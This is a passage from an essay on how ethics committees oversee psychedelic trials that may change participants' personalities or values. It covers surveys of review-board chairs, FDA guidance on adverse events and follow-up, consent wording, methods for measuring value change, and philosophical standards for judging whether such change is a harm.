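Committees appear to think more about the day of the dose than about the years after it. Robinson, Xiong and colleagues (2026) surveyed committee chairs in October and November 2024 for *US Institutional Review Board Perspectives Regarding Psychedelic Research*. Of the 529 chairs they invited, 212 completed most of the questionnaire, and about a third of these had professional experience with psychedelics.

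On several topics, between 33 and 53 per cent of the chairs were more concerned about studies that give people psychedelics than about other research. These topics included legal, employment and other social risks, bias from hopes of benefit, participants' safety, consent and the inclusion of vulnerable people. The researchers do not single out lasting change of personality or values among the chairs' concerns, though some chairs may have had it in mind when answering about consent or safety. Five-sixths of the chairs agreed with requiring extensive monitoring of dosing sessions.

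Depending on the question, 35 to 51 per cent of the chairs said they lacked knowledge about the risks and benefits of psychedelics. Yet most were as confident reviewing psychedelic studies as they were reviewing other studies. Both can be true, because a chair who knows little about a drug can still check its dose, the screening of participants and the emergency plan, though those checks would not reveal a risk to values.

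Investigators describe similar priorities. *Researchers' Experiences with IRB Oversight of Psychedelic Research* (Neitzke‐Spruill, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans who had led psychedelic studies. Eleven said their committees had raised concerns about safety, six about consent and five about the law. Safety concerns included emergency procedures, blood pressure, suicidal thoughts, drug storage and when a participant could go home. One committee asked whether the team should run background checks in case someone tried to steal the drug. The paper does not report any committee raising concerns about a lasting change of values.

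When Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues asked investigators what ethics committees ought to know, seven mentioned the drugs' effects and only three mentioned long-term effects. One of the three wanted committees to understand that a sudden change can improve one part of a person's life and destabilise others. This investigator also pointed out that participants who have left the study are no longer the committee's responsibility. If a participant's marriage ends two years later because her priorities have changed, the committee will probably never hear about it.

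These counts may understate how often people think about the problem. The interviewers asked open questions, so an investigator who did not mention long-term change may still have considered it important. They also spoke only to investigators who had won approval for at least one study, which would have excluded a researcher whose only proposal was refused because it might change people's values. All 20 described their current dealings with committees as positive or neutral.

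Some committees seem to be cautious about the wrong things. Six investigators objected to keeping participants overnight as unnecessary, and one thought participants would hate it. A night in hospital might protect someone who is still confused in the evening, but it does nothing about a change that appears over the following months.

Baylor College of Medicine's guide, which draws on the survey and the interviews, covers the subject a little more fully. It lists consent to a "potential transformative experience" among the unsettled questions and advises committees to ask researchers to explain their approach. It also recommends checking how the team will help participants understand the drug's transformative potential and how long the team will follow them. Baylor's companion guide, *Engaging Your IRB* (2026), tells investigators to justify any follow-up shorter than a year.

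Neither guide mentions that personality or values might change, so a committee member would have to work out what "transformative" covers. A researcher could satisfy the guides by telling participants that the experience may be profound and hard to describe. A participant might reasonably think this refers only to the session itself, and not to lasting effects on parts of her life such as her marriage.

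### Is a welcome effect an adverse event?

In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs for sale, finalised its guidance on psychedelic trials. Researchers and regulators had disagreed about whether to count the drugs' intended effects as adverse events. One participant may weep with terror for an hour and later call that hour the turning point in her recovery, while another may feel bliss for hours. If an adverse event is an "untoward medical occurrence", neither experience clearly qualifies.

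King & Spalding's *FDA’s New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) reports that, under the FDA's guidance, investigators should record euphoria, hallucinations and changes in cognition "even if subjects do not describe these effects as adverse", and even if the effects might be how the treatment works. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that wants its drug approved has a strong reason to follow it.

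The argument for recording every effect is that investigators have a stake in the result. If they could leave out any effect they considered therapeutic, the safety record would depend on their theory of the treatment. An investigator who believed that terror was therapeutic could report few adverse events even if many participants were terrified.

The case against recording these effects as adverse events is that the label is misleading. If most participants have a recorded adverse event because they felt joyful, a reader may overlook the one who became paranoid. One investigator interviewed by Neitzke-Spruill's team said that committees should not automatically treat difficult experiences as bad outcomes. Others object to the FDA's reason for recording these effects. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that Marks and Cohen disputed the 2023 draft's description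 of hallucinations and emotional changes as "abuse-related" events.

The final guidance still links these effects to the potential for abuse. King & Spalding's lawyers think the FDA is collecting data that could justify tight legal controls on psychedelics after approval, and the FDA's stated reason fits that interpretation. Recording euphoria helps the agency judge whether people will misuse a drug, which is a separate question from whether the drug changes their values.

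Both sides are partly right, because recording an event and judging it to be harmful are separate tasks. An investigator can record that a participant was terrified for an hour and later valued the experience. A committee reading the results could then make its own judgement. Baylor College of Medicine recommends that committees look for a clear definition of adverse events in each study and ask how the team will tell an expected difficult experience from a problem it must report.

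After treatment for depression, Martin cheerfully gave up visiting his brother and giving to charity. If that treatment had been psilocybin, the monitors would have recorded his euphoria during the session, but the FDA's guidance would not clearly require anyone to record the later change. An investigator might call the change an "alteration in cognition", but the FDA's examples and its reason for recording such alterations both suggest that the term refers to the drug's immediate effects.

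Other parts of the guidance could be read more broadly. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Psychedelics*, reports that sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, should identify the frequency, severity and duration of all effects on the central nervous system. A lasting change of temperament might count as such an effect. But the FDA says it wants to know about changes in thought and perception over time to help decide how long to monitor people, when they can safely go home and whether they can drive.

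The FDA has accepted that investigators should record some mental effects even when participants are pleased with them. Committees could still apply the same rule to marked changes in what participants care about. Investigators would then record Martin's case despite his cheerfulness.

A research team that carefully lists the changes it expects could also report fewer of them than a careless team would. If the protocol warns that participants may lose interest in old commitments, that loss of interest may no longer count as an *unanticipated* problem, which researchers must report promptly. The committee can avoid this by asking the team to report regularly how many of the expected changes have occurred.

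### How long researchers follow participants

The FDA wants trials in chronic illnesses, such as major depression, to compare the drug with a control after 12 weeks, while patients and assessors still don't know who received which. According to King & Spalding, the FDA says the most informative trials continue blinded follow-up, typically for 12 months. Its earlier draft, *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), recommended a year of follow-up after week 12, without blinding.

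The FDA's twelve-month follow-up is long enough to show whether a change in personality or belief lasts a year. MacLean's volunteers were still more open after more than a year, and Timmermann's showed some changes in belief at six months. But the FDA intends the follow-up to show whether symptoms return and whether patients need another dose. A researcher could follow the guidance exactly by phoning participants every month and asking only about their sleep and mood.

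Adding questions about personality and values would take little extra work, because the team has to contact participants anyway. The answers would be easier to interpret if the comparison group had still not taken psilocybin, because recovery from depression can itself change how people live. However, many trials offer psilocybin to the comparison group once the main part is over. This seems fair to those patients, but the team can then no longer see how people change without the drug.

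### What participants are told

According to Baker Donelson's summary, the FDA wants consent forms to tell participants that they may have prolonged changes in perception, cognition and judgement, and that they will be more vulnerable and suggestible during the session. The 2023 draft described changes that persist "for many hours". A form could meet this standard without mentioning that a participant's personality or values might be different a year later.

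Paul Appelbaum, an American psychiatrist, wants consent forms to warn patients that they may have lasting or permanent changes in personality, values or beliefs, according to PsychiatryOnline. He points out that the prospect may excite people who seek new experiences and terrify those who are more conservative. Trials may therefore fill up with people who would like to be changed, and their reports of how they feel afterwards would be a poor guide to how a reluctant patient might react.

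A committee also has to decide how strongly to word the warning. "This drug may change your values" is true but gives the reader almost no idea how likely the change is. "Many people become religious" would present a survey of selected users as a prediction. A fairer version might read: "Some people say that their beliefs or priorities changed for months or years after taking this drug. We do not know how often this happens, or how often the drug is the cause." Baylor's guide supports this approach in general terms, since it calls for committees to check that forms convey scientific uncertainty. For comparison, it refers them to Cheung and colleagues' 2025 analysis of consent documents from psychedelic trials.

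### Enhanced consent

In 2021 William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued that a standard consent process is not enough for psilocybin. As well as relieving symptoms, the drug can significantly change a patient's personality and worldview, and the experience is hard to put into words. They proposed "enhanced consent", a fuller discussion than psychiatrists usually have about a medicine, and suggested prompts for it. For example, a doctor might ask a devout patient how she would feel if her faith became stronger, weaker or different, and whether she wants to discuss this with her husband before she decides.

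One objection is that psychedelics do not deserve special treatment, because psychotherapy also changes people's personalities and openness rose as much with escitalopram as with psilocybin. An investigator in the interviews made the related point that nobody can fully explain chemotherapy to a patient who has not had it. These comparisons show that psilocybin is less unusual than its reputation suggests. But if a common antidepressant also changes people's personalities, doctors have a reason to tell patients about that as well as about psilocybin's effects. Chemotherapy is a weaker comparison because it is not supposed to work by changing how patients see the world. Even a longer conversation may not settle whether anyone can properly consent to an experience that changes her values.

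The warning might also help to cause the change. People who hear that psilocybin often brings spiritual insight may expect it, and the drug makes them more suggestible. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a brief neutral warning and the other half a longer discussion, then comparing their beliefs some months later. Until then, a sensible compromise is to mention changes in several directions and avoid inspiring stories. Saying nothing would not remove the problem, because many volunteers have already read enthusiastic accounts.

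Enhanced consent might also frighten away patients who would benefit. Some deterrence is acceptable. A woman with mild depression who declines because she does not want to risk her faith has used the information as intended. It would be more worrying if a man with severe depression declined because the form made a rare change sound common. The remedy is accurate wording, which is difficult while researchers know so little about how often people change.

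Longer conversations also take staff time. One investigator told Neitzke‐Spruill and colleagues that an ethics committee had insisted on having a psychiatrist at every consent discussion, although screening later excluded about half the candidates. A team could save some of this time by obtaining ordinary consent for the screening tests and holding the long discussion only with people who pass. That discussion has to come before the dose, because a participant under the influence of the drug is in no state to reconsider whether she wants her outlook to change.

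## How can a change in someone's values be measured?

After treatment for depression, Martin cheerfully stopped visiting his brother in prison. A committee that wants researchers to notice such changes needs to require an endpoint, an outcome that the protocol defines before the trial begins. An example is the number of participants whose score for concern about other people, at 6 and 12 months, is at least 13 points lower than before treatment. If the committee only told researchers to "monitor values", they could comply by asking one vague question at the last visit.

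This endpoint has a baseline (the score before treatment), an instrument (whatever produces the score), a threshold (13 points) and a follow-up period. The baseline is hard to obtain because a depressed patient's answers partly reflect the depression. Researchers can ask a relative what the patient was like before the illness, but the relative may misremember. *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum* relied on caregivers to rate neurological patients' past and present personality, and lists this as a limitation. Follow-up should include several measurements, since a change that fades after a month is less worrying than one that is still growing after a year.

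### Questionnaires about traits and values

Most personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well dozens of short statements describe them. The scores are fairly stable. For a 2017 paper on one such questionnaire, Christopher Soto and Oliver John tested students twice, eight weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.8. Psychologists call this correlation the test-retest reliability.

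These questionnaires mostly measure a person's manner and habits, and measure little of what the person cares about. The trait closest to Martin's change is agreeableness, which includes compassion, politeness and trust. But Martin may be as polite and trusting as ever, and still feel sorry for anyone he meets, so his agreeableness score might fall by only a point or two.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed questionnaires about values. In one version, people rate several dozen values by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. In another, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to help those around him, and say how much each person is like them. The answers give scores for ten broad values, including benevolence (care for the people one is close to), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), power and tradition.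 When people have retaken a questionnaire after a few weeks, their two sets of scores have typically correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the value and the version.

Some people rate everything as important, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The adjusted scores show how much each value matters to a person relative to the others. This helps when comparing people, but it can hide apathy. If a brain implant made a woman care much less about everything, and all her ratings fell by the same amount, her adjusted scores would not change. A team looking for apathy should also report the unadjusted ratings.

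### Games, dilemmas and records

People can describe themselves as generous without giving anything away, so researchers also observe what they do. In the dictator game, a participant receives a sum such as ten dollars and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of more than a hundred such experiments found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average, and that over a third gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything, so people who reject low offers give up money to punish unfairness.

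A single decision about ten dollars is a noisy measure of generosity, because it depends on whether the participant is short of cash that week or remembers what she did last time. In 2019, Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues found a similar problem with measures of self-control. Questionnaire scores were much more stable on retesting than scores from behavioural tasks. Games played with strangers also can't show whether a participant has stopped caring about her brother.

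Moral dilemmas can detect severe changes. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, reports consistent differences in the moral judgements of people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint. These patients often judge accidental harm to be intentional and attempted harm to be permissible. But a test that detects such severe changes may miss a milder loss of concern. It can also miss unkind behaviour at home if the person gives kind answers.

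Records of everyday behavior avoid some of these problems. Before treatment, Martin could list a few commitments that matter to him, and the team could later count his prison visits and donations. These counts would have almost no measurement error, but the team would need his permission to collect them, and they would cover only the commitments he thought to list.

### Reports from people who know the participant

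Relatives and friends see a participant in many situations and can compare her with how she used to be, but they are not always better judges than she is. In a 2010 study, Simine Vazire found that people judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but that friends were better at judging qualities people like to think they have, such as intelligence. Generosity is presumably another such quality. Relatives of patients with brain stimulators have also reported a loss of forethought that the patients themselves did not report.

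Informants see only part of a participant's life, and their own interests may affect what they report. Martin's sister now has to make all the prison visits, so she may exaggerate how much he has changed. Informants also tend to see changes they like as a return to the real person. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe earlier research in which adults thought of another person's "true self" as morally good. A wife who approves of her husband's new generosity may therefore say that he is "more himself than ever" and report no change. Researchers would learn more by asking her how often he helps other people now and how often he did a year ago.

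### Which changes make someone seem like a different person?

A trial team can't ask relatives about every trait. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most important to who someone is.

In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Depending on the version, he loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience, or he does not change. Participants rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when Jim had not changed, 3.7 when he had lost his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was neutral, participants on average only mildly disagreed that the patient without a conscience was still Jim.

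Two of the later experiments covered many more traits. In one, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it permanently removed a single trait. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each change in the friend would alter his true self.

| Kind of trait | Pill (average, 0–100) | Old friend (average, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 |
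| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

Both moral improvement and moral decline counted as change. A friend who had become honest or generous scored 61 points for change on average, compared with 71 for one who had become cruel.

Strohminger and Nichols think moral traits matter most because we keep track of individuals largely to choose whom to befriend and cooperate with. Honesty is more important for this purpose than a sense of humour. Their results also count against two rival explanations, that people care most about whatever affects the whole mind and that they care most about whatever makes someone distinctive. A worse attention span, which affects the whole mind, mattered less than rudeness, and rare changes mattered slightly less than common ones.

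These were imaginary cases. In a second study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity (2015)*, Strohminger and Nichols questioned 248 people from online support groups about a patient they knew, usually their husband or wife. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The three groups of patients had about equal difficulty with daily life. Yet when respondents rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a five-point scale, the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

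The respondents also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 non-moral traits, such as humour and curiosity. Moral change was the best predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language problems had a small effect (0.15). Changes in memory, mood and the non-moral traits had no measurable effect once the statistical model included the other changes. Respondents who saw more moral change also tended to report a worse relationship with the patient.

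Strohminger and Nichols chose to ask observers partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their condition. But the same respondent rated both the patient's moral traits and his identity, on one occasion and from memory. A wife who felt she had lost her husband might have rated him as less loyal for that reason. The finding about memory is also uncertain, because the estimated effect of memory loss among the 114 Alzheimer's patients was about half that of moral change, and a larger study might have found it significant. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* found no correlation between a patient's memory problems and how continuous the carer felt the relationship to be, which supports the original conclusion.

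Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that these studies are about similarity, not identity. Jim without a conscience is very unlike his old self, but he still owes his old debts and his passport is still valid. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this objection by asking about obligations. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's, and that there was only enough medicine to save one of the two patients. When both patients had lost their consciences, 23 per cent would save neither, compared with 5 per cent when both had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues took this as a sign that people were thinking partly about identity. A simpler explanation is that people are reluctant to save anyone who has no conscience.

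Everett and colleagues' second experiment, which was preregistered, did not reproduce the basic effect. After no mental change, 26 per cent of participants thought neither patient was the real loved one, compared with 31 per cent after loss of memory and 33 per cent after loss of conscience. The differences were not significant. Most earlier studies had found the effect, including one with children aged eight to ten, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why this experiment did not.

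*Putting your money where your self is* points out that the line between moral and other traits is also blurred. Strohminger and Nichols counted conscientiousness as moral in the pill experiment, although it is one of the Big Five personality traits.

Starmans and Bloom's objection matters little to a committee that wants to know how much Martin differs from his former self. The research gives the committee good reason to ask relatives about honesty, loyalty and kindness, which a Big Five questionnaire alone would measure poorly. It does not show that a change in these traits is harmful, since the imagined friend also seemed different after becoming more generous.

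### How large must a change be?

Nobody gets exactly the same score twice. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a "reliable change index" to determine whether one person's score has moved further than measurement error would explain. It divides the change by the spread of changes that would appear if nobody had really changed:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S, where S = s√(2(1 − r)).

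Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's scores before and after, s is the standard deviation of scores in the group, and r is the test-retest reliability. If RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, measurement error alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a change that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose a scale of concern for others has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. Then S is 10 × √0.4, or about 6.3, and 1.96 times this is about 12.4. By this test, a fall from 50 to 40 is not a reliable change, but a fall from 50 to 37 is. This is why the example at the beginning used 13 points.

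The threshold depends heavily on the instrument's reliability. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting a true 10-point loss (one standard deviation) in one person, assuming normally distributed measurement errors.

| Test-retest reliability | Points needed | Chance of detecting a true loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 15.2 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 61% |

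With a reliability of 0.8, the team would miss nearly two-thirds of the people who had changed this much. If the errors in separate tests were independent, testing everyone twice before treatment and twice afterwards, and averaging each pair of scores, would help as much as raising the reliability to 0.9.

The index also produces false alarms. If 30 participants had not changed, the chance that at least one would show a "reliable" loss on the scale would be about 53 per cent. A committee should therefore compare the number of losses with the number in a control group. A control group also helps with practice effects, which are changes in scores that come from having taken the test before. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review, discusses ways of allowing for these effects and recommends that researchers describe their method in full, because the index now has several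 versions.

A reliable change may still be unimportant. Jacobson and Truax therefore also tested whether a psychotherapy patient had moved from the range of scores typical of people with the problem into the range typical of people without it. If the two groups averaged 40 and 60, the cutoff would be about 50. Values have no equivalent cutoff, because there is no agreement on which people have a healthy level of concern for others. The committee could instead judge whether a change is large enough for relatives to usually notice, or ask participants beforehand which losses they would mind most, as one team did with Parkinson's patients.

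A trial may also find no changes, but this is weak evidence of safety if the trial is small. If the true rate of some harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. According to *The First Positive* (2022), it agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point when n is above 30.

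If none of 30 participants loses concern for others, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take 300 participants with no cases. These figures assume that the team noticed every case. If the questionnaire detects only 35 per cent of the people who have changed, the true rate could be roughly a quarter even if the team finds no cases among 30 participants.

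### When a treatment changes what the answers mean

Larger trials and better scales reduce random error, but they do not help if the treatment changes how people understand the questions. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, though in interviews they said that the course had helped. Howard argued that they had learned to recognise their own dogmatism and were judging themselves by a stricter standard. He called this "response shift".

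Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as a change in a score that is not fully explained by change in what the score is supposed to measure. They discuss three ways this can happen, each of which could affect a study of values.

- *Recalibration* is a change in a person's standard. Before treatment, Martin may have compared himself with saints and called himself "slightly generous". If he now compares himself with his colleagues, he may call himself "very generous" while giving nothing away.
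- *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what a word means to someone. After taking a psychedelic, a woman might start to count animals among the "others" she should care for. She might then rate herself as less caring than before because she still eats meat.
- *Reprioritisation* is a change in how much different parts of life matter to someone. Martin may say that his life is going better than ever, because his relationship with his brother no longer affects his answer.

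Researchers who study quality of life treat reprioritisation as a nuisance because it makes scores hard to compare, but it is the change that a committee concerned about values wants a trial to detect. A rise in participants' reported quality of life therefore can't show that their values have stayed the same, and may partly result from a change in them.

Psychiatric treatment seems especially likely to cause response shift. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that recovery, clearer thinking and learning about one's illness can all change how a patient answers. How often it happens is less certain. *Response shifting* reviews 14 studies that used interviews and other qualitative methods, and the researchers in every study inferred that response shift had occurred. But they were looking for it, so their agreement is weak evidence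 of how common it is.

Howard's remedy was the "then-test". After treatment, participants rate how they are now and how they were before, so that they apply the same standard to both. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, a patient who rated his pain as 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6, so his pain has fallen by one point instead of three.

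But Bill may be misremembering his pain. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people work out their past states from how they are now and how much they believe they have probably changed, rather than simply recalling them. A participant who expects psilocybin to open her mind may therefore remember herself as more narrow-minded than she was. With values, the treatment may also alter a person's opinion of his former self. Martin might now say that he was never generous and only visited his brother out of guilt. A then-test would record almost no loss of generosity. His ratings would not show whether he is right about his old motives or is reinterpreting them to fit his new outlook.

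### What observers and behaviour can add

Martin's sister has not had the treatment, so it can't have altered her standards directly. If he says he is as caring as ever and she reports a steep decline, the team has a reason to investigate. But her standards can shift too. After nursing him through years of depression, she may overlook much else out of relief that he gets up in the morning. She may also expect a change if she knows what treatment he had, and Martin is free to tell her.

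Researchers can also detect a shifting standard by having participants rate the same fictional people before and after treatment. Suppose participants read about a woman who gives 1 per cent of her income to charity. If Martin used to call her "a little generous" and now calls her "very generous", his standard has changed, and the team should not take the rise in his own score at face value. Political scientists have used such descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, to compare survey answers from different countries. The method works only if people judge themselves and the fictional characters by the same standard.

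Comparing two effective treatments can also help. If patients who recover on psilocybin and patients who recover on an ordinary antidepressant reinterpret the questions in the same way, the shift will cancel out when researchers compare the groups, but any shift that psilocybin alone produces will remain.

Behavioural measures avoid much of the problem, because a five-dollar gift is the same amount whatever the giver means by "generous". But participants may still see the test differently the second time. Someone who once treated the dictator game as a test of character may later treat it as a silly game with the researchers' money, and keep more of it without having become less generous.

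Daily conduct can also change for reasons unrelated to values. Martin may have stopped visiting his brother because the prison moved his brother 300 miles away, or because his brother asked him not to come. So if a participant's behaviour changes markedly, the team needs to interview both the participant and someone who knows him before it records a change in his values.

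## By whose values is the change judged, and can anyone consent to it?

Suppose a trial team has established that Martin changed, after his sister confirmed it and interviews ruled out simpler explanations. The committee must still decide whether the change is a harm or a benefit. Before treatment, Martin would have been ashamed to abandon his brother. Now he thinks he wasted a day on him every month for years. Committees normally defer to people about what is good for them, but Martin's opinions before and after treatment conflict.

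### Parfit's nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

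Normally the person who received a promise can release you from it. If you promise to wake a friend at five and he then tells you not to bother, you no longer have to. Parfit thought the nobleman's wife might reasonably feel that her husband could not release her in this way, because she made her promise to the young man and only the young man could release her.

The young man's ideals are attractive, which makes it easy to side with him. If he had instead been a harsh landlord who made his wife promise never to let him lower the rents, and had grown kinder with age, few people would want her to keep that promise. A committee that sides with a participant's earlier values should therefore check that it isn't doing so just because it shares them.

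### Earlier values or later values?

Suppose Martin could have recovered from depression in two ways. In the first, he stops caring about his brother and about charity, and in the second, he keeps his old commitments. He would rate the first life 4 out of 10 and the second 8 by his earlier values, but the first 9 and the second 6 by his later values.

| Standard | Value of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
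| Earlier values | 4 − 8 = −4 | Harm |
| Later values | 9 − 6 = +3 | Benefit |
| Both, with equal weight | (−4 + 3) / 2 = −0.5 | Slight harm |
| Each life by the values he would hold while living it | 9 − 8 = +1 | Slight benefit |

One obvious reason to judge a change by the participant's earlier values is that the participant holds them when signing the consent form. Using them also prevents researchers from justifying a change merely by making participants like it. But earlier values may come from ignorance or illness. Before treatment, some people with anorexia might see a full recovery as a loss. A man who despises immigrants might regard becoming tolerant as corruption, and a committee that always judged by earlier values would have to treat that change as a harm.

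One reason to judge a change by the person's later values is that the later person has to live with the result and has experienced both ways of life. A new father knows more about fatherhood than he did when he swore never to have children. But an intervention can itself cause the person to approve of it. Ana's edit weakens her pleasure in company, so afterwards she will not much mind being alone. An experimenter could add a second edit that made her delighted with the first, and the two edits together would then be an even greater benefit by her later values.

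Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, makes this point with vampires. If no vampire regrets becoming one, that is little reassurance, because vampires judge their lives by vampire values. He also quotes a comparison with religious conversion, after which "one doesn't want to be any different".

Later approval of a choice can be reasonable without showing that the choice was good. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued this in 2009, using the example of a teenager who has a baby. The mother loves her child and is glad she had him, but it doesn't follow that she was right to conceive at that age.

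A patient's approval can still count even if the treatment caused it, since most people who recover from depression are glad to be well. A committee can ask whether the approval depends on the treatment continuing. With a brain stimulator, doctors can ask the patient whether he endorses the change while the device is on and again while it is off. If he says yes both times, his approval counts for more. This test isn't possible after psilocybin, but the team can still ask the patient for his reasons and consider whether they would make sense to someone who had not taken the drug.

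### Giving weight to both

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. Let w be the weight on Martin's earlier values, and 1 − w the weight on his later ones. The value of the change is then

w(4 − 8) + (1 − w)(9 − 6) = 3 − 7w.

The change is a benefit if the weight w is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and a harm if it is above. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in choosing their weights. That is reasonable for someone deciding about his own life, but a committee that chose a weight for a stranger would largely decide whether the change counted as a benefit to him.

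The method also relies on a point meaning the same before and after treatment. If the treatment made Martin more enthusiastic about everything, his new 9 may be no better than his old 8. This is again the problem of response shift, which no questionnaire has fully solved. Weighting also doesn't prevent manufactured approval. With equal weights, an experimenter would only need to raise the later Martin's preference for his new life from 3 points to just over 4 for the harm to be scored as a benefit.

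In a 2006 article on prudence, the philosopher Krister Bykvist imagined someone who will wish he were single if he marries, and will wish he were married if he stays single. Bykvist argued that how you would feel about a life you don't lead is irrelevant to what is prudent. Roughly, the man should compare how much he would like marriage as a husband with how much he would like single life as a bachelor.

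This standard, the last in the table, gives a sensible answer to the marriage puzzle but is less suitable for judging an experiment that alters what people want. The earlier Martin's horror at his future life does not count, because he never leads that life while holding his old values. A procedure that made people very easily pleased would do well by this standard, even if everyone who heard of it beforehand was appalled.

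### A standard that depends on neither

A committee could set aside both of Martin's opinions and decide that close relationships are good for people whether or not they want them. By this standard, Martin has lost something however cheerful he is, and an edit that changed his opinion would not change the committee's judgment.

But committee members would have to agree on which things are good and how much each matters. If a participant lost her faith, a devout member might see a grave harm where an atheist saw an improvement. Asking whether the change is true to the "real" person would not avoid the disagreement, since people tend to think the true self is good, and they judge what is good by their own standards. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) worries that if other people use their own views of the good to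 decide which values are really the patient's, they may interfere with a life that is hers to lead.

None of these standards works in every case, but a committee does not always have to choose between them. A change is a harm by either set of values if the participant would condemn it both before and after, as someone who had gambled away her savings probably would. It is a benefit if she would welcome it at both times, as with relief from compulsions she has always hated.

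When a participant's values before and after a study conflict, the earlier values should decide which changes are listed as risks. The study has not yet influenced those values, and the participant must use them to decide whether to join. Listing a change as a risk does not forbid it. A man who despises immigrants can read that the study might make him more tolerant, and decline to join if he objects to that.

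### What a "personality change" may put at stake

Patients and doctors use phrases such as "a different person" for several kinds of change. Pugh argues that researchers should distinguish these changes because they matter for different reasons.

*Well-being* is how well someone's life goes for her. Asking whether she likes a change is a start, but Pugh thinks the answer is often superficial. In one study, Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues found that some patients with Parkinson's disease felt estranged from themselves because they had lost something and felt powerless, while others felt that treatment had restored the self their illness had taken away. Patients can also dislike a change and still think it reflects who they are. For example, someone ill since youth may find healthy life difficult but regard it as her own.

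*Autonomy* is the ability to decide and act by one's own values. A treatment can interfere with it by changing behaviour without changing values. Pugh describes an elderly man who became aggressively hypersexual during brain stimulation and admitted, once the urges had passed, that he could not control them. He can still judge by his own values whether the treatment is worth this side effect. But if stimulation changes a patient's values, the patient will use the changed values to decide whether to continue. Pugh therefore considers a change of values potentially more serious. The limited interviews with patients treated for OCD suggest that such changes are not typical.

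A person's traits and choices are *authentic* if they are truly her own. On one view, each person has a fairly fixed true self, and a change is authentic if it fits that self. Martin's change would then be inauthentic if his loyalty was part of his true self. On another view, which Pugh attributes to the philosopher David DeGrazia, people create themselves, so authenticity depends more on how the change came about and whether the person autonomously made it her own. Martin never set out to become less loyal. He noticed one day that he no longer saw the point. He might make the change his own later by thinking it through, though he has shown no sign of wanting to.

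*Narrative identity* can suffer when a person cannot fit a change into the story of her life. The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that people must be able to explain their own stories, and that the stories must fit the facts. She thinks changes caused directly by a brain stimulator may fail these tests, because the patient cannot honestly describe them as her own development. Françoise Baylis replies that the patient's consent can supply the explanation, since "I agreed to the treatment, and it changed me" is an intelligible part of a life story. But this explanation is much weaker for a participant who was not warned about the change, because she did not knowingly agree to it. Committees therefore have another reason to insist on a warning.

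A single questionnaire is unlikely to capture all this. Pugh mentions a study of 27 Parkinson's patients in which interviews revealed important changes that several personality scales had missed.

### Why losing numerical identity would be different

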